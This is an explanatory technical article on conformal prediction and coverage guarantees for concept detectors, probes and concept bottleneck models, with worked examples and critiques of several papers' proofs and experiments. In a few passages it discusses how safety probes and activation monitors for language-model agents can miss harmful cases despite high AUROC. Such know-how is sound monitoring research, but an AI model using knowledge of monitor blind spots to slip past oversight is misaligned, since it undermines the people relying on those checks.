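# Statistical guarantees for concept detectors: conformal prediction, coverage and their assumptions

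## Concept scores, conformal prediction and what a guarantee says

A concept detector is a function that scores whether a human-defined concept is present in a neural network's input or internal state. The concept might be "pedestrian" in a camera image, "this statement is true" in a sentence, or "this request is harmful" in a message to a chatbot. Many detectors are probes, which are small classifiers, usually linear, that researchers train on a network's activations (the numbers its layers compute between input and output). Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns these scores into sets of answers with a bounded error rate. It assumes nothing about the detector and fairly little about the data. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) traces the idea to Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik in 1998, and the commonly used version, split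 conformal prediction, to Papadopoulos and colleagues in 2002.

Bounded error rates matter most to people who write safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. Suppose a safety case relies on a probe that flags harmful requests for human review. If 1 request in 100 is harmful and the probe misses at most 5% of the harmful ones, then on average at most 5 requests in 10,000 are both harmful and unflagged. The writer can use that figure in the next step of the argument, but has to state next to it that it holds only for requests like those used to establish the 5% bound.

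### Why a raw score is not an error rate

Suppose a probe reads a chatbot's activations during a request and returns 0.93 for "harmful". This score comes from a sigmoid, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which maps any real number z to a value between 0 and 1. Here z is about 2.6. Doubling the probe's weights and intercept would double z and raise the score to 0.994, but the probe would still rank requests in the same order. Nothing in the formula ties the score to how often such requests turn out to be harmful, even though it looks like a probability. Angelopoulos and Bates (2023) make the same point in *Conformal Prediction* about the outputs of softmax, the many-class version of the sigmoid, which may be arbitrarily overfit and give the user no guarantee that they are any good.

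Accuracy, the share of correct answers on a test set, combines two kinds of error. The miss rate is the share of harmful requests that the probe fails to flag, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless requests that it flags. On a test set of 500 harmful and 500 harmless requests, a probe with 90% accuracy makes 100 errors. If all of them are misses, the miss rate is 20%. If all are false positives, the miss rate is zero. Accuracy also depends on the proportion of requests that are harmful. In a stream where 1% are harmful, the probe with only misses would be 99.8% accurate, and the probe with only false positives 80.2%.

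A common way around this is to report the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a random harmful request scores above a random harmless one. It does not depend on the mix of harmful and harmless requests, but it also does not measure performance at any particular threshold, so two probes with an AUROC of 0.95 can perform very differently. With probe A, 5% of harmless requests score above every harmful one, and the rest score below them all. With probe B, 5% of harmful requests score below every harmless one, and the rest score above them all. If each threshold is set so that at most 1% of harmless requests trigger a flag, probe A catches no harmful requests and probe B catches 95% of them.

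Real probes are less extreme, but the gap is large enough to matter. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) tested monitors that read the activations of language-model agents. In one setting, a monitor with an AUROC of 0.957 caught only 64% of positive cases at the threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate. AUROC can even favour the worse detector. The detectors in *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) predict whether a language model is sensitive to shortcuts in a family of related physics problems. The one with the highest AUROC combined hidden states with other features, and it missed 71.4% of the sensitive families at a threshold that flagged 10% of the stable ones. A simpler baseline, fitted to the entropy (roughly, the spread) of the model's output probabilities, missed 64.3%. The panel had only 135 families, so the difference is fewer than ten families and might not hold in a larger test.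 Still, either miss rate would be alarming in a safety case, and a reader given only the AUROC would not see it.

### Split conformal prediction

The safety case therefore needs a threshold and a bound on the error at that threshold that accounts for the limited number of labelled examples. Split conformal prediction provides both. The detector's output on an input x is p(x), a number between 0 and 1. The procedure has five steps.

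1. Train the detector on one set of labelled examples, then freeze it.
2. Choose a nonconformity score s(x, y), a number that measures how badly the answer y fits the input x, with larger meaning worse. For a detector with two answers, a natural choice is s(x, present) = 1 − p(x) and s(x, absent) = p(x).
3. Collect n fresh labelled examples, the calibration set, and compute the nonconformity score of each example with its true label. Call these S₁, …, Sₙ.
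4. Choose an error level α and sort the n scores. The threshold q̂ is the k-th smallest, where k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ and the brackets mean rounding up.
5. For a new input x, return the prediction set C(x), which contains every answer y with s(x, y) ≤ q̂.

The theorem is that coverage, the probability that the prediction set contains the true answer, is at least 1 − α. This bound holds for any detector, however accurate, and any number n of calibration examples, provided the calibration examples and the new example are exchangeable. Examples are exchangeable if reordering them leaves their joint distribution unchanged, so the same n + 1 examples are equally likely to arrive in any order.

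The proof uses the nonconformity score, Sₙ₊₁, that the new input would have if its true answer were known. Because the examples are exchangeable and the detector is frozen, the n + 1 scores are exchangeable too. If no two scores are equal, Sₙ₊₁ is equally likely to have any rank among them, so it is among the k smallest with probability k/(n + 1). In that case, at most k − 1 calibration scores lie below it, so it lies below q̂ and the true answer is in the set. Otherwise, at least k calibration scores lie below it, so it exceeds q̂ and the true answer is missing. Without ties, coverage is therefore exactly k/(n + 1), which by the choice of k is at least 1 − α and exceeds it by less than 1/(n + 1). Ties can raise coverage but cannot bring it below 1 − α.

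With n = 99 and α = 0.1, k = ⌈100 × 0.9⌉ = 90, so q̂ is the 90th smallest score and coverage is 90/100. The "+ 1" in the formula accounts for the new example. With n = 100, the formula gives k = ⌈101 × 0.9⌉ = 91 and coverage of 91/101, about 90.1%. Without the "+ 1", k would be 90 and coverage would be 90/101, about 89.1%, which is below the 90% target.

The procedure also needs a minimum amount of calibration data. When n + 1 is smaller than 1/α, k is larger than n. No calibration score has that rank, so the procedure sets q̂ to infinity and puts every answer in every set. Avoiding this takes at least 9 calibration examples at an error level of 10%, 99 at 1%, and 999 at 0.1%, however good the detector is.

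The probability in the theorem is taken over random draws of both the calibration set and the new input. Once a team has drawn its 99 examples and fixed its threshold, its detector has a particular coverage, perhaps 92% or perhaps 86%. By a formula that Angelopoulos and colleagues give for independent examples with untied scores, the standard deviation of this coverage across calibration draws is about 3 percentage points when n = 99 and α = 0.1. It shrinks roughly as one over the square root of n. *ConformalGuard* (2026), which uses conformal thresholds on classifier scores to gate actions, reports a similar problem with a target false-positive rate of 1%. With 100 calibration examples, the average rate stayed below the target, but the rate varied enough that single draws could exceed it, and the paper recommends at least 1,000 legitimate examples. Other bounds hold with high confidence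 for one fixed calibration set, but they require a more cautious threshold.

### What exchangeability allows and excludes

Examples drawn independently from one distribution are exchangeable. So are examples drawn at random without replacement from a finite pool, even though each draw affects what remains for the next. A team with a log of a million requests can therefore label a few hundred chosen at random, and the guarantee then covers another random request from the same log.

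The guarantee does not automatically cover next month's requests, and it does not cover data whose order matters. In *Quantifying Predictive Uncertainty Without Distributional Assumptions Via Conformal Prediction*, Barber gives a time series with dependence as her example of data that does not qualify, even when the series is stationary, meaning its statistical behaviour does not change over time. Consecutive frames from a car's camera are such a series, because each frame resembles its neighbours and shuffling them would visibly change the sequence. Ninety-nine frames from one drive hold far less information than ninety-nine frames from separate drives, but the formula counts them the same.

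Changing what counts as one example can sometimes make the examples exchangeable. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) uses a probe to raise an alarm when a robot is about to fail at a task. A vision-language-action model takes in camera images and an instruction and outputs the robot's movements. The probe produces a score at every step, but the steps of one attempt are not exchangeable, so the method calibrates on only the highest score from each successful attempt. If a new successful attempt is exchangeable with the earlier ones, the rank of its highest score among theirs is uniformly distributed, and the chance of any false alarm during the attempt is at most α.

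The guarantee also assumes that the detector was fixed without using the calibration examples. If the detector was trained on them, their scores will tend to be lower than those of new inputs, because it has already fitted them, and the threshold will be too low. A subtler version of the same mistake is to train two detectors, compare them on the calibration set and then calibrate the better one on the same examples. This choice favours the detector that happened to do well on those examples, so the guarantee no longer follows, as Angelopoulos and colleagues ask readers to explain in an exercise. Choosing between detectors on a third set of labelled data avoids the problem.

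Exchangeability applies to the labels as well as the inputs. The "true answer" in the theorem is the label that the labelling process would have assigned to the new input. If annotators systematically mark a certain kind of harmful request as harmless, a prediction set with 90% coverage contains the annotators' label 90% of the time, with their mistakes counted as correct answers. More calibration data from the same annotators does not fix this problem.

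When deployment data follow a different distribution from the calibration data, the rank of the new score is no longer uniform, so the coverage proof fails at its second step. Weighted versions of the method can restore coverage for some kinds of shift, but they require knowing or estimating how the distribution changed.

### Two answers, four sets

For a concept with two possible answers there are four possible prediction sets: {present}, {absent}, both answers, and the empty set. Which of them can occur depends on the threshold. Suppose the threshold, the 90th smallest of the 99 calibration scores, is 0.62. Then "present" enters the set when 1 − p(x) ≤ 0.62, that is, when the detector's output is at least 0.38, and "absent" enters when the output is at most 0.62. Above 0.62 the set is {present}, below 0.38 it is {absent}, and in between it contains both. A set with both answers is always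 correct, but the operator learns from it only that this detector cannot settle the case at this error level. It is then sensible to pass the input to a person or a slower system.

Now suppose that the detector is much better and the 90th smallest score is 0.2. "Present" needs an output of at least 0.8 and "absent" an output of at most 0.2, so everything in between gets the empty set. Empty sets are expected here, even though one of the two answers must be true, because the detector is more accurate than the target requires. A looser threshold would include more than 90% of true answers, so the procedure tightens it until the error rate is back near 10%, and those errors fall on the ambiguous inputs. An operator can safely replace every empty set with both answers, because adding answers to a set never lowers coverage.

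A detector with 90% coverage can be right less than 90% of the time when it gives a single answer, although people tend to read the figure as the accuracy of those answers. If half of all inputs get both answers, that half is correct by construction, and the other half needs to be correct only 80% of the time for the total to reach 90%. Anyone who relies on the single answers has to measure their error rate separately or use a method that conditions on them.

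### Rare concepts

A worse problem is that a detector can meet the coverage target while missing every instance of a rare concept, and most dangerous things are rare. The theorem guarantees marginal coverage, which is an average over all inputs, whatever their true label. Suppose the concept occurs in 1% of inputs and a detector always answers "absent". Out of 10,000 inputs, it is right on the 9,900 that do not contain the concept and wrong on the 100 that do. Its marginal coverage is 99%, so it would meet a target of 90%, 95% or 99%.

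Conformal prediction is not designed to produce this detector, but marginal coverage does not exclude it. With 99 calibration examples from such a stream, about one contains the concept, so the 90th smallest score depends almost entirely on the examples without it. In general, if the concept has prevalence π, marginal coverage of 1 − α guarantees only that the miss rate is at most α/π. At π = 1% and α = 10%, this bound is 10, which is no restriction because a miss rate cannot exceed 1. Guaranteeing a miss rate of at most 5% from marginal coverage alone would require α = 0.05%, and therefore at least 1,999 calibration examples. With exactly 1,999, the threshold would be the largest calibration score.

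It is better to calibrate each class separately. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that split conformal prediction then achieves class-conditional coverage, which is coverage that holds among the inputs of each true class. To decide whether "present" belongs in the prediction set, the procedure compares that label's score only with those of calibration examples in which the concept was present. It treats "absent" in the same way, using the examples in which the concept was absent. The proof applies the same rank argument within each class.

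To control the miss rate with 199 calibration examples that contain the concept, the rule flags every new input whose detector output is at or above the 10th smallest calibration output. If a new input contains the concept, its output is equally likely to take any of the 200 positions when ranked with the calibration outputs. The rule misses it only if it ranks among the lowest 10, so the miss probability is at most 10/200, or 5%. In the earlier notation, α is 5%, k is ⌈200 × 0.95⌉ = 190, and the 190th smallest nonconformity score comes from the example with the 10th smallest output.

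This calculation doesn't depend on prevalence. If harmful requests go from 1% of traffic to 3% but look the same as before, the 5% guarantee still holds. However, the 199 positives must be exchangeable with the positives the detector will be used on, and collecting them can take a lot of work. At a prevalence of 1%, finding 199 positives by random sampling means labelling about 19,900 inputs. It takes less work to have testers write harmful requests or to generate them with another model. The 10th smallest output can still be used, but the 5% then applies to requests from those testers or that model. The theorem doesn't establish that real attackers write similar requests, so that has to be checked empirically. Many safety cases will probably be weakest here.

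The rule also puts no limit on false alarms. Suppose the threshold that keeps misses at 5% also flags 10% of negatives. Out of 10,000 inputs, the detector flags 95 of the 100 positives and 990 of the 9,900 negatives, so fewer than 9% of the flags are correct. Calibrating on negatives bounds the false-positive rate by the same argument, but one threshold cannot always satisfy both bounds. If the scores overlap too much, a detector that must keep misses below 5% and false alarms below 1% will return both answers for inputs in the overlap, and someone then has to deal with those inputs.

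Splitting the calibration set by language, camera or any other finite grouping, and calibrating separately in each group, gives coverage in each group. This is called Mondrian conformal prediction, and each group needs at least roughly 1/α calibration examples of its own. Without further assumptions, no useful method can guarantee coverage for each individual input when inputs vary continuously, so that no exact input ever recurs. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that a method with this guarantee is essentially no better than one that ignores the input and returns every possible answer with probability 1 − α and none otherwise. A 5% bound on misses therefore applies to a population of positives and is not the probability of having missed a particular request.

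### Errors that come in degrees

A detector that marks the pedestrian pixels in an image can miss 3% of them or 60%, and requiring it to find every one would be too strict to be useful. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) describes a procedure that bounds the expected value of a loss instead of the probability of leaving out the true answer. In its simplest form, the loss lies between 0 and 1 and never rises as the threshold becomes more cautious. The fraction of pedestrian pixels missed is one such loss. The procedure chooses the least cautious threshold at which (total loss on the n calibration examples + 1)/(n + 1) is at most α. The added 1 is the worst possible loss on the unseen example. With n = 99 and α = 0.1, the total loss may be at most 9. If the loss is 1 when the set leaves out the true answer and 0 otherwise, at most 9 of the 99 scores may exceed the threshold, which is again the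 90th smallest score.

The conditions carry over as well. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) assumes that the calibration and test examples are exchangeable. If the loss involves a trained model, the model must stay fixed and the examples must be exchangeable given its training data. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) extends the approach to losses that can both rise and fall as the threshold moves. The share of flags that are false can do this, because a stricter threshold removes true flags along with false ones. For any loss, the bound is on an average. This matters a great deal for a car's safety case, because an expected pixel loss of 5% could mean either that the detector misses 5% of each pedestrian's pixels or that it finds nineteen pedestrians perfectly and misses the twentieth altogether.

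### Calibrated probabilities, coverage and useful sets

The word "calibrated" also has a second meaning, which has little to do with thresholds. A detector has calibrated probabilities if the concept is present in 20% of the inputs that it scores 0.2, and likewise for every other value. This is a good property, but it is different from coverage and from the ability to find the concept. If the concept occurs in 1% of inputs, a detector that outputs 0.01 for every input has perfectly calibrated probabilities but an AUROC of 0.5, the same as guessing. Angelopoulos and colleagues make the point about calibration for constant predictions in general.

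Calibrated probabilities are also hard to certify. The usual measure is the expected calibration error, the average gap between the detector's output and the actual frequency of the concept at that output. When outputs vary continuously, hardly any two inputs share a value, so nobody can observe the frequency at each one. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that any upper bound on the error that is valid for all distributions must then typically be at least as large as the detector's average absolute error, however much data there is. Researchers therefore group the outputs into bins and compare averages. *Confidence Without Cause*, for instance, reports an error of 0.093 for one of its monitors alongside a ten-bin diagram. Researchers can bound the binned error, with a margin of about 0.08 for 1,000 independent examples at 95% confidence, but it can be far smaller than the true error. In one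 textbook example, the true calibration error is 0.5 while the two-bin version is close to zero.

Coverage, by contrast, is easy to guarantee, even for a worthless detector. Let p(x) be noise, uniform between 0 and 1 and unrelated to the input. With a large calibration set and α = 0.1, q̂ settles near 0.9. Outputs between 0.1 and 0.9, which make up 80% of inputs, get both answers. The top 10% get {present} and the bottom 10% get {absent}, and together these single answers are right half the time. Total coverage is 80% plus half of 20%, which is 90%, as the theorem requires. Angelopoulos and Bates note that the guarantee always holds, but the usefulness of the sets depends mainly on the score function.

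Usefulness means small prediction sets, or few false alarms for a given miss rate, and it has to come from the detector rather than from a different statistical method applied to it. A theorem in the textbook by Angelopoulos and colleagues shows that any method that guarantees marginal coverage for all exchangeable data, and does not depend on the order of its training examples, is equivalent to full conformal prediction (the form without data splitting) with some choice of score. If the sets are too large, the detector therefore needs a better score.

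*ConformalGuard* acknowledges that a raw threshold chosen in hindsight, using the test labels, could reproduce the conformal decision boundary, because both act on the same ordering of scores. The conformal step sets the threshold beforehand, using only legitimate calibration examples. One of the scorers tested was GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. Under the deterministic conformal threshold for a 1% false-positive rate, its recall (the share of positive cases caught) fell from 0.887 to 0.564, and the paper concludes that it would reject this scorer for deployment. Breaking ties between equal scores at random raised recall to 0.800, with a false-positive rate of 1.1% on the test data. But 17.2% of the test decisions then depended on the random draw, so two actions with the same score could receive different verdicts.

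## Prediction sets for the concepts in an image classifier

A concept bottleneck model is a classifier that first predicts named concepts and then predicts its label from them. For example, a bird classifier might score a photograph for "red wing", "hooked beak", "webbed feet" and "crest", then pass the four scores to a second network, the prediction head, which predicts the species. The concepts also serve as an explanation of the label, so a wrong concept misleads the user even when the species is right. *Towards Modeling Uncertainties of Self-explaining Neural Networks via Conformal Prediction* (Qian, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) introduced unSENN, an early method that guarantees coverage for the concepts and is meant to extend the guarantee to the label. The concept guarantee holds under the usual conformal assumptions, but the label guarantee requires a condition that the paper leaves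 out, and coverage in one of the paper's experiments appears to fall below the guaranteed level.

### A score for a whole list of concepts

In unSENN, a candidate answer is a complete list of the concepts in the image. Let p₁, …, p_C be the model's concept scores, each between 0 and 1, and let c₁, …, c_C be a candidate list, with 1 for present and 0 for absent. In the simplest version of the method, the nonconformity score is the total distance between the two:

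s(x, c) = |c₁ − p₁| + |c₂ − p₂| + … + |c_C − p_C|

The general version ranks the concepts by predicted score, counts the distance for the top K in full and multiplies the distance for the rest by a weight λ₂. Setting λ₂ to 1 gives the formula above, and setting it to 0 ignores every concept outside the top K.

Suppose the bird model outputs 0.9 for red wing, 0.8 for hooked beak, 0.3 for webbed feet and 0.1 for crest. The list closest to these outputs is red wing and hooked beak, at a distance of 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.7. Adding webbed feet raises the distance to 1.1, and removing hooked beak instead raises it to 1.3. If the calibrated threshold is 1.2, the prediction set contains the first two lists, which differ only in whether they include webbed feet.

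Theorem 1 in the paper guarantees that the prediction set contains the true list with probability at least 1 − α if the calibration images and the new image are exchangeable. The proof applies the rank argument from the previous section to these distances, so it works for any frozen concept predictor. The guarantee covers all the concepts at once, which is stronger than covering each one separately. Twenty separate detectors with 95% coverage each and independent errors would all be right on only 36% of images.

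However, Qian and colleagues write the score in two ways and treat them as equal. One is the distance to the true list of concepts. The other, which doesn't use the concept labels, adds up 1 − p for the K highest-scoring concepts and λ₂p for the rest. In general, the two are equal only if the K highest-scoring concepts are the true ones. If the bird really had a red wing and webbed feet, the distance would be 1.7, but with K = 2 and λ₂ = 1 the label-free expression would still give 0.7.

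A threshold calibrated on the label-free expression would reflect how unsure the model is, whether or not it is right. Every candidate list for a new image would get the same score, so the prediction set would contain either all possible lists or none. Theorem 1 would still hold, but the sets would be useless. The method only makes sense with the distance, and anyone who reimplements it should check which expression their code computes.

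### From concepts to labels

unSENN turns concept scores into a prediction set by searching for the labels the head could output if the scores moved by no more than the calibrated distance. With the threshold of 1.2, the search might lower hooked beak from 0.8 to 0.5 and raise webbed feet from 0.3 to 0.7, a total change of 0.7. If the head then outputs "duck", the method adds that label to the prediction set. It repeats the search for every label with a technique from adversarial attacks, adjusting the scores by gradient descent to raise the head's output for the chosen label above all the others.

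The search starts from the predicted concepts because the true ones are unknown. This substitution is harmless when λ₂ is 1. If the true list is within 1.2 of the predicted scores, a search of everything within 1.2 of those scores includes it.

Theorem 3 states that the label set contains the true label with probability at least 1 − α, again assuming only exchangeability. Its proof, in the appendix, shows that the nonconformity scores of the calibration images and the new image are exchangeable, and infers the label guarantee directly from that. But exchangeable scores only imply that the concept sets probably contain the true concepts. The label guarantee also depends on how the head maps concepts to labels. Suppose the concepts are the ten digits, the label is one of five ranges (0–1, 2–3 and so on), and the head outputs "0–1" whatever the concepts are. The concept sets are still valid,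 but every label set is {0–1}, which is right for about a fifth of the images.

The theorem is therefore false as stated. It needs the assumption that the head returns the true label when given the true concepts. Strictly, the head must do this for scores close to the true concepts, because its inputs are the raw scores before the sigmoid, and no finite raw score corresponds to exactly 0 or 1. Even a well-trained head can fail this condition, for example when two species share the same list of concepts, because no head can name both correctly from the list alone.

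The gradient search adds another gap. If it finds scores that produce "duck", the label belongs in the set, but it can also miss such scores when they exist and wrongly leave the label out. A guarantee requires the method to err towards inclusion, keeping a label unless it can prove that no such scores exist.

### What the experiments tested

Qian and colleagues tested unSENN on two image data sets. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the concept was the digit and the label was its range. On CIFAR-100, the 100 image classes served as concepts and 20 superclasses as labels, so that "baby", "boy", "girl", "man" and "woman" all belonged to "people". The researchers held out 10% of the data for calibration and repeated each experiment 10 times. They compared unSENN with a naive method that adds answers in order of the model's probabilities until the total passes 1 − α. The table gives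 the share of true concepts missing from the prediction sets.

| Target error | MNIST, unSENN | MNIST, naive | CIFAR-100, unSENN | CIFAR-100, naive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.7% | 0.3% | 4.4% | 7.3% |
| 10% | 9.4% | 0.3% | 9.1% | 10.0% |
| 15% | 13.9% | 0.4% | 13.7% | 12.1% |
| 20% | 17.4% | 0.5% | 17.7% | 13.6% |

unSENN met the target every time. The naive method missed it on CIFAR-100 at 5% and was far too cautious on MNIST. These error rates come without average sizes for the concept sets, though, so they don't show how much a user would learn from the sets.

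These experiments are also a weak test of a method meant for lists of concepts. Each image has exactly one true concept, so predicting it is ordinary classification with 10 or 100 classes. In a street scene or a bird photograph, many concepts occur together, and their errors add up in the distance. Suppose a model scores 20 concepts and is confidently wrong about three of them in more than 5% of images. Each confident error adds nearly 1 to the distance, so the threshold for 95% coverage will be close to 3. In a clear image, the closest list might be at a distance of 0.5. Changing any one concept in that list adds at most 1, so the changed list is still well within the threshold. The prediction set therefore includes lists with and without each of the 20 concepts, and the user cannot tell from it whether any given concept is present. Theorem 1 still holds, but this problem would not show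 up in a test with one concept per image.

At a 10% target, the paper reports a "label coverage" of 98.8% on MNIST and 84.7% on CIFAR-100, but it counts only sets that contain the true label and no other. A set with two labels, one of them correct, counts as a failure. The figure therefore measures how often the method gives a single correct answer, rather than coverage.

Even so, the reported numbers limit how high the actual coverage could be. An unSENN label set always contains the model's current prediction, because the search can leave the concept scores unchanged. Since no set is empty, the average set size of 1.03 on CIFAR-100 means that at most about 3% of sets had more than one label. Even if all of those contained the true label, coverage would be about 88%, below the promised 90%. Standard conformal prediction on the labels scored lower on the paper's measure, at 80.5% with an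 average set size of 1.15, but the proof of its coverage guarantee has no gap.

Setting λ₂ to 0 in the experiments may have contributed to the shortfall. Calibration then counted the distance only for the top-ranked concepts, whereas the search as printed limits the total movement of all the concepts. A threshold calibrated on part of the distance is too small for a search that counts all of it, so the search can miss the true list even when that list's calibration score is below the threshold.

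### Prototypes without concept labels

Some networks learn their own concepts. They compress each image into a short vector, learn a set of typical vectors called prototypes, and classify a new image by its distance to each prototype. Nobody has labelled these prototypes, so there is no true list of concepts for a prediction set to contain. A coverage guarantee is therefore meaningful only for the image's class label.

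For these networks, Qian and colleagues use a different nonconformity score. It measures how far the prototype distances would have to move before the head assigned the true label with a classification loss below a small threshold. This score uses the label directly, so the conformal proof applies to the label without any assumption about the head. The version with less supervision therefore has the sounder label guarantee. The method needs one correction, because it approximates the score with a fixed number of gradient steps during calibration but uses a different search to decide which labels to include. Running the same steps for every candidate label and comparing the result with the calibration threshold would make the guarantee exact, however poor the approximation.

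On MNIST, the prototype version gave a single correct label for 98.4% of images, with an average set size of 1.00. The network's test accuracy was also 98.4%, so the sets seem to have been little more than its ordinary predictions. They don't show that a given prototype represents a concept such as a closed loop. Showing that would require defining the concept, labeling held-out images for it and calibrating on those labels.

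Zhang, Barry and Brandao (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability*, train a model that learns a prototype for each class, a list of zeros and ones for the named concepts. The nonconformity score of a class label is the distance between the predicted concept scores and that class's prototype. Calibration uses only the class labels, so the guarantee doesn't cover the concepts. An image can be close enough to the right prototype even when several of its predicted concepts are wrong. This probably happens often on CUB, a data set of bird photographs with 312 concepts, where the model's concept accuracy of 94.9% amounts to about 16 wrong concepts per image.

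The results on CUB also show why empty sets have to count as errors. With a target of 95%, Zhang and colleagues report a "set accuracy" of 94.97%, but 53.3% of the sets were empty. An empty set cannot contain the true label, so coverage over all the images was at most 46.7%, and about 44% if the reported accuracy refers to the non-empty sets. An unlucky draw of a reasonably large calibration set would not explain so large a gap. The paper notes that accuracy on CUB was much lower in testing than in training. Calibrating on images that also influenced training would produce this pattern. On RIVAL10, a data set of everyday objects, only 5.4% of sets were empty and nearly all the others were correct, so coverage was close to the target.

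### Intervals, abstention and claims about importance

*Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic–Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (Mukherjee, Bailleux and colleagues, 2026) gives each concept a probability interval instead of a prediction set. Its model works with text rather than images and has five prediction heads trained with different settings. If the heads give probabilities between 0.6 and 0.8 that a restaurant review praises the service, the interval is [0.6, 0.8]. This interval has no coverage guarantee, although it looks like a confidence interval. Five heads trained on the same reviews can all output about 0.9 for a concept that is present in only 60% of such cases. Adding heads can widen the interval but never narrow it, so its width depends partly on how many heads the designer chose to train.

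The paper's theoretical result is that if every concept probability lies within its interval and the label classifier is linear, simple arithmetic gives exact upper and lower bounds on the classifier's output for each label. These bounds would help with unSENN's label search because they can rule out labels, but they are only as reliable as the intervals. In the experiments, disagreement between the heads had a rank correlation of 0.287 with prediction errors on restaurant reviews. A separate output, trained to predict disagreement between annotators, had a correlation of 0.785 with that disagreement. Both could help a team decide which cases to check by hand, although neither bounds an error rate.

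Conceptual safeguards handle uncertain concepts by abstaining or asking a person. Joren, Marx and Ustun (2024), in *Classification with Conceptual Safeguards*, average the head's output over all possible concept lists, weighting each list by its probability. The model abstains if the resulting label probability lies between τ and 1 − τ. In their paper, "coverage" means the share of cases that the model answers, so a model with 100% coverage could be wrong half the time. They guarantee accuracy of at least 1 − τ on the answered cases, provided the label probabilities are calibrated, which is a strong condition because calibration is hard to certify.

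The averaging also assumes that the image adds no information about the label beyond the concepts, and that the concepts are independent of each other given the image. If the concepts are dependent, the average can be wrong even when each concept detector is calibrated. For example, if two concepts each have a probability of 50% but always occur together, both are present 50% of the time, but multiplying their probabilities gives 25%. When the probabilities are not calibrated, Joren and colleagues suggest tuning τ on a calibration set, which is closer to the conformal approach.

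When the model abstains, the safeguard asks a person to confirm the concepts that are likely to change the label probability most. It ranks them by q(1 − q)d², where q is the concept's probability and d is how much its presence changes the label probability. The method assumes the person's answer is correct. On a flycatcher recognition task with τ = 0.05, an ordinary bottleneck model answered 26.9% of cases. With a 20% budget for human confirmation, it answered 46.2% when the questions were chosen at random, while the safeguard with targeted questions answered 84.6%. On a skin cancer task with the same threshold and budget, the safeguard answered no cases.

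A bottleneck model can also mislead its users about which concepts matter for the label. Xu, Fukuchi and colleagues (2023), in *Statistically Significant Concept-based Explanation of Image Classifiers via Model Knockoffs*, aim to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of unimportant concepts among those a method selects as important. For each concept they generate a knockoff, an artificial variable that mimics the concept's relationship to the other concepts but carries no extra information about the label. They then fit a linear model to the concepts and knockoffs together and compare each concept's coefficient with its knockoff's. An unimportant concept is no more likely to have the larger coefficient than its knockoff, so the number of knockoffs with the larger coefficient by a given margin is a good estimate of the number of unimportant concepts with the larger coefficient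 by the same margin. The method selects the concepts whose coefficients are larger by at least t, where t is the smallest margin at which (1 + number of knockoffs larger by at least t)/(number of concepts larger by at least t) is at most the target rate.

This bound applies to a list of concepts for a whole task and doesn't guarantee that the model has detected any concept correctly in any image. Calling a concept "important" here means only that its score has a nonzero coefficient in the best linear prediction of the class label. That coefficient can be zero for a concept that matters only in combination with another, and it will usually be nonzero for a score that has picked up information about the label during training. With standard training, the test selected more than 80% of the concepts, and Xu and colleagues had to add a penalty during training to get shorter lists.

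Exact knockoffs are difficult to generate, so the experiments used approximate ones. On photographs of celebrities with artificial labels, where the important concepts were known, the method kept the false discovery rate below its 10% target. Selecting concepts by the size of their coefficients alone often exceeded that target. For real labels, the important concepts are not known. When the task was to predict gender, the method often selected "no beard" and "wearing earrings", but also "young" and "blond hair". The last two could be false discoveries or real patterns in the photographs, and the experiment cannot show which.

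## Guarantees for concepts and labels that must agree logically

Neuro-symbolic concept bottleneck models use a neural network to predict the concepts, then derive the label from them with fixed logical rules instead of a learned prediction head. In a standard benchmark, the input is two images of handwritten digits, the concepts are the digits, and the label is their sum.

Separate prediction sets for the digits and the sum can contradict each other. For example, the sum set might contain 11 when no pair in the digit set adds up to 11. *Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based Models* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) describes COCOCO, a method that removes such contradictions after calibration. It still guarantees coverage for both sets, but at a lower level than for either original set, and the guarantee depends on the rules being right.

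### Deduction, abduction and a single revision

Suppose the images show a 7 and a 5, and calibration has produced the set {1, 7} for the first digit, {5, 6} for the second and {11, 12, 13} for the sum. The digit sets allow the pairs (1, 5), (1, 6), (7, 5) and (7, 6).

Deduction applies the rule forwards, from concepts to labels, so the four pairs give the labels 6, 7, 12 and 13. Abduction applies the rule backwards and collects every pair of digits that adds up to 11, 12 or 13. There are 21 of these, and most look nothing like the images.

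COCOCO keeps the sums that are in both the calibrated set and the deduced set, which leaves 12 and 13. It keeps the pairs that are in both the calibrated set and the abduced set, which leaves (7, 5) and (7, 6). A second pass would remove nothing, because every surviving pair adds up to a sum in the original sum set, and that sum survives because the pair produces it. Likewise, every surviving sum keeps at least one pair. Bortolotti and colleagues also prove that the result is the largest consistent selection from the two original sets.

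An earlier method by Ramalingam, Park and Bastani revises only the labels. In this example, it would drop the sum 11 but keep the pairs (1, 5) and (1, 6), whose sums are not in the sum set. On a chest X-ray task, Bortolotti and colleagues found that on average only 55% of the concept lists in that method's sets led to a label in the matching label set.

### An error budget for every concept

The digit set in the example combines two smaller sets, one for each image, and it contains the true pair only if each smaller set contains its true digit. COCOCO uses the union bound, by which the probability of at least one failure is at most the sum of the separate failure probabilities. It therefore divides a total error of β equally among k concepts and allows each an error of β/k. With two digits and β = 0.1, each image's set needs 95% coverage.

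With this construction, each concept can have its own calibration set, so no image needs labels for every concept. unSENN uses a single score for the whole list, which avoids dividing β among the concepts but requires calibration images labeled for every concept. When β is divided among many concepts, each concept's budget becomes very small. If k = 20 and β = 0.1, each concept gets 0.005, and a finite threshold needs at least 1/0.005 − 1 = 199 calibration examples. Bounding the miss rate of each concept at this level therefore requires at least 199 positive examples of every concept.

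The sets also grow, because to reach 99.5% coverage an ordinary detector has to return both answers whenever it is uncertain. If it returns both for 10 of the 20 concepts in an image, the combined set contains 2¹⁰ = 1,024 lists of answers.

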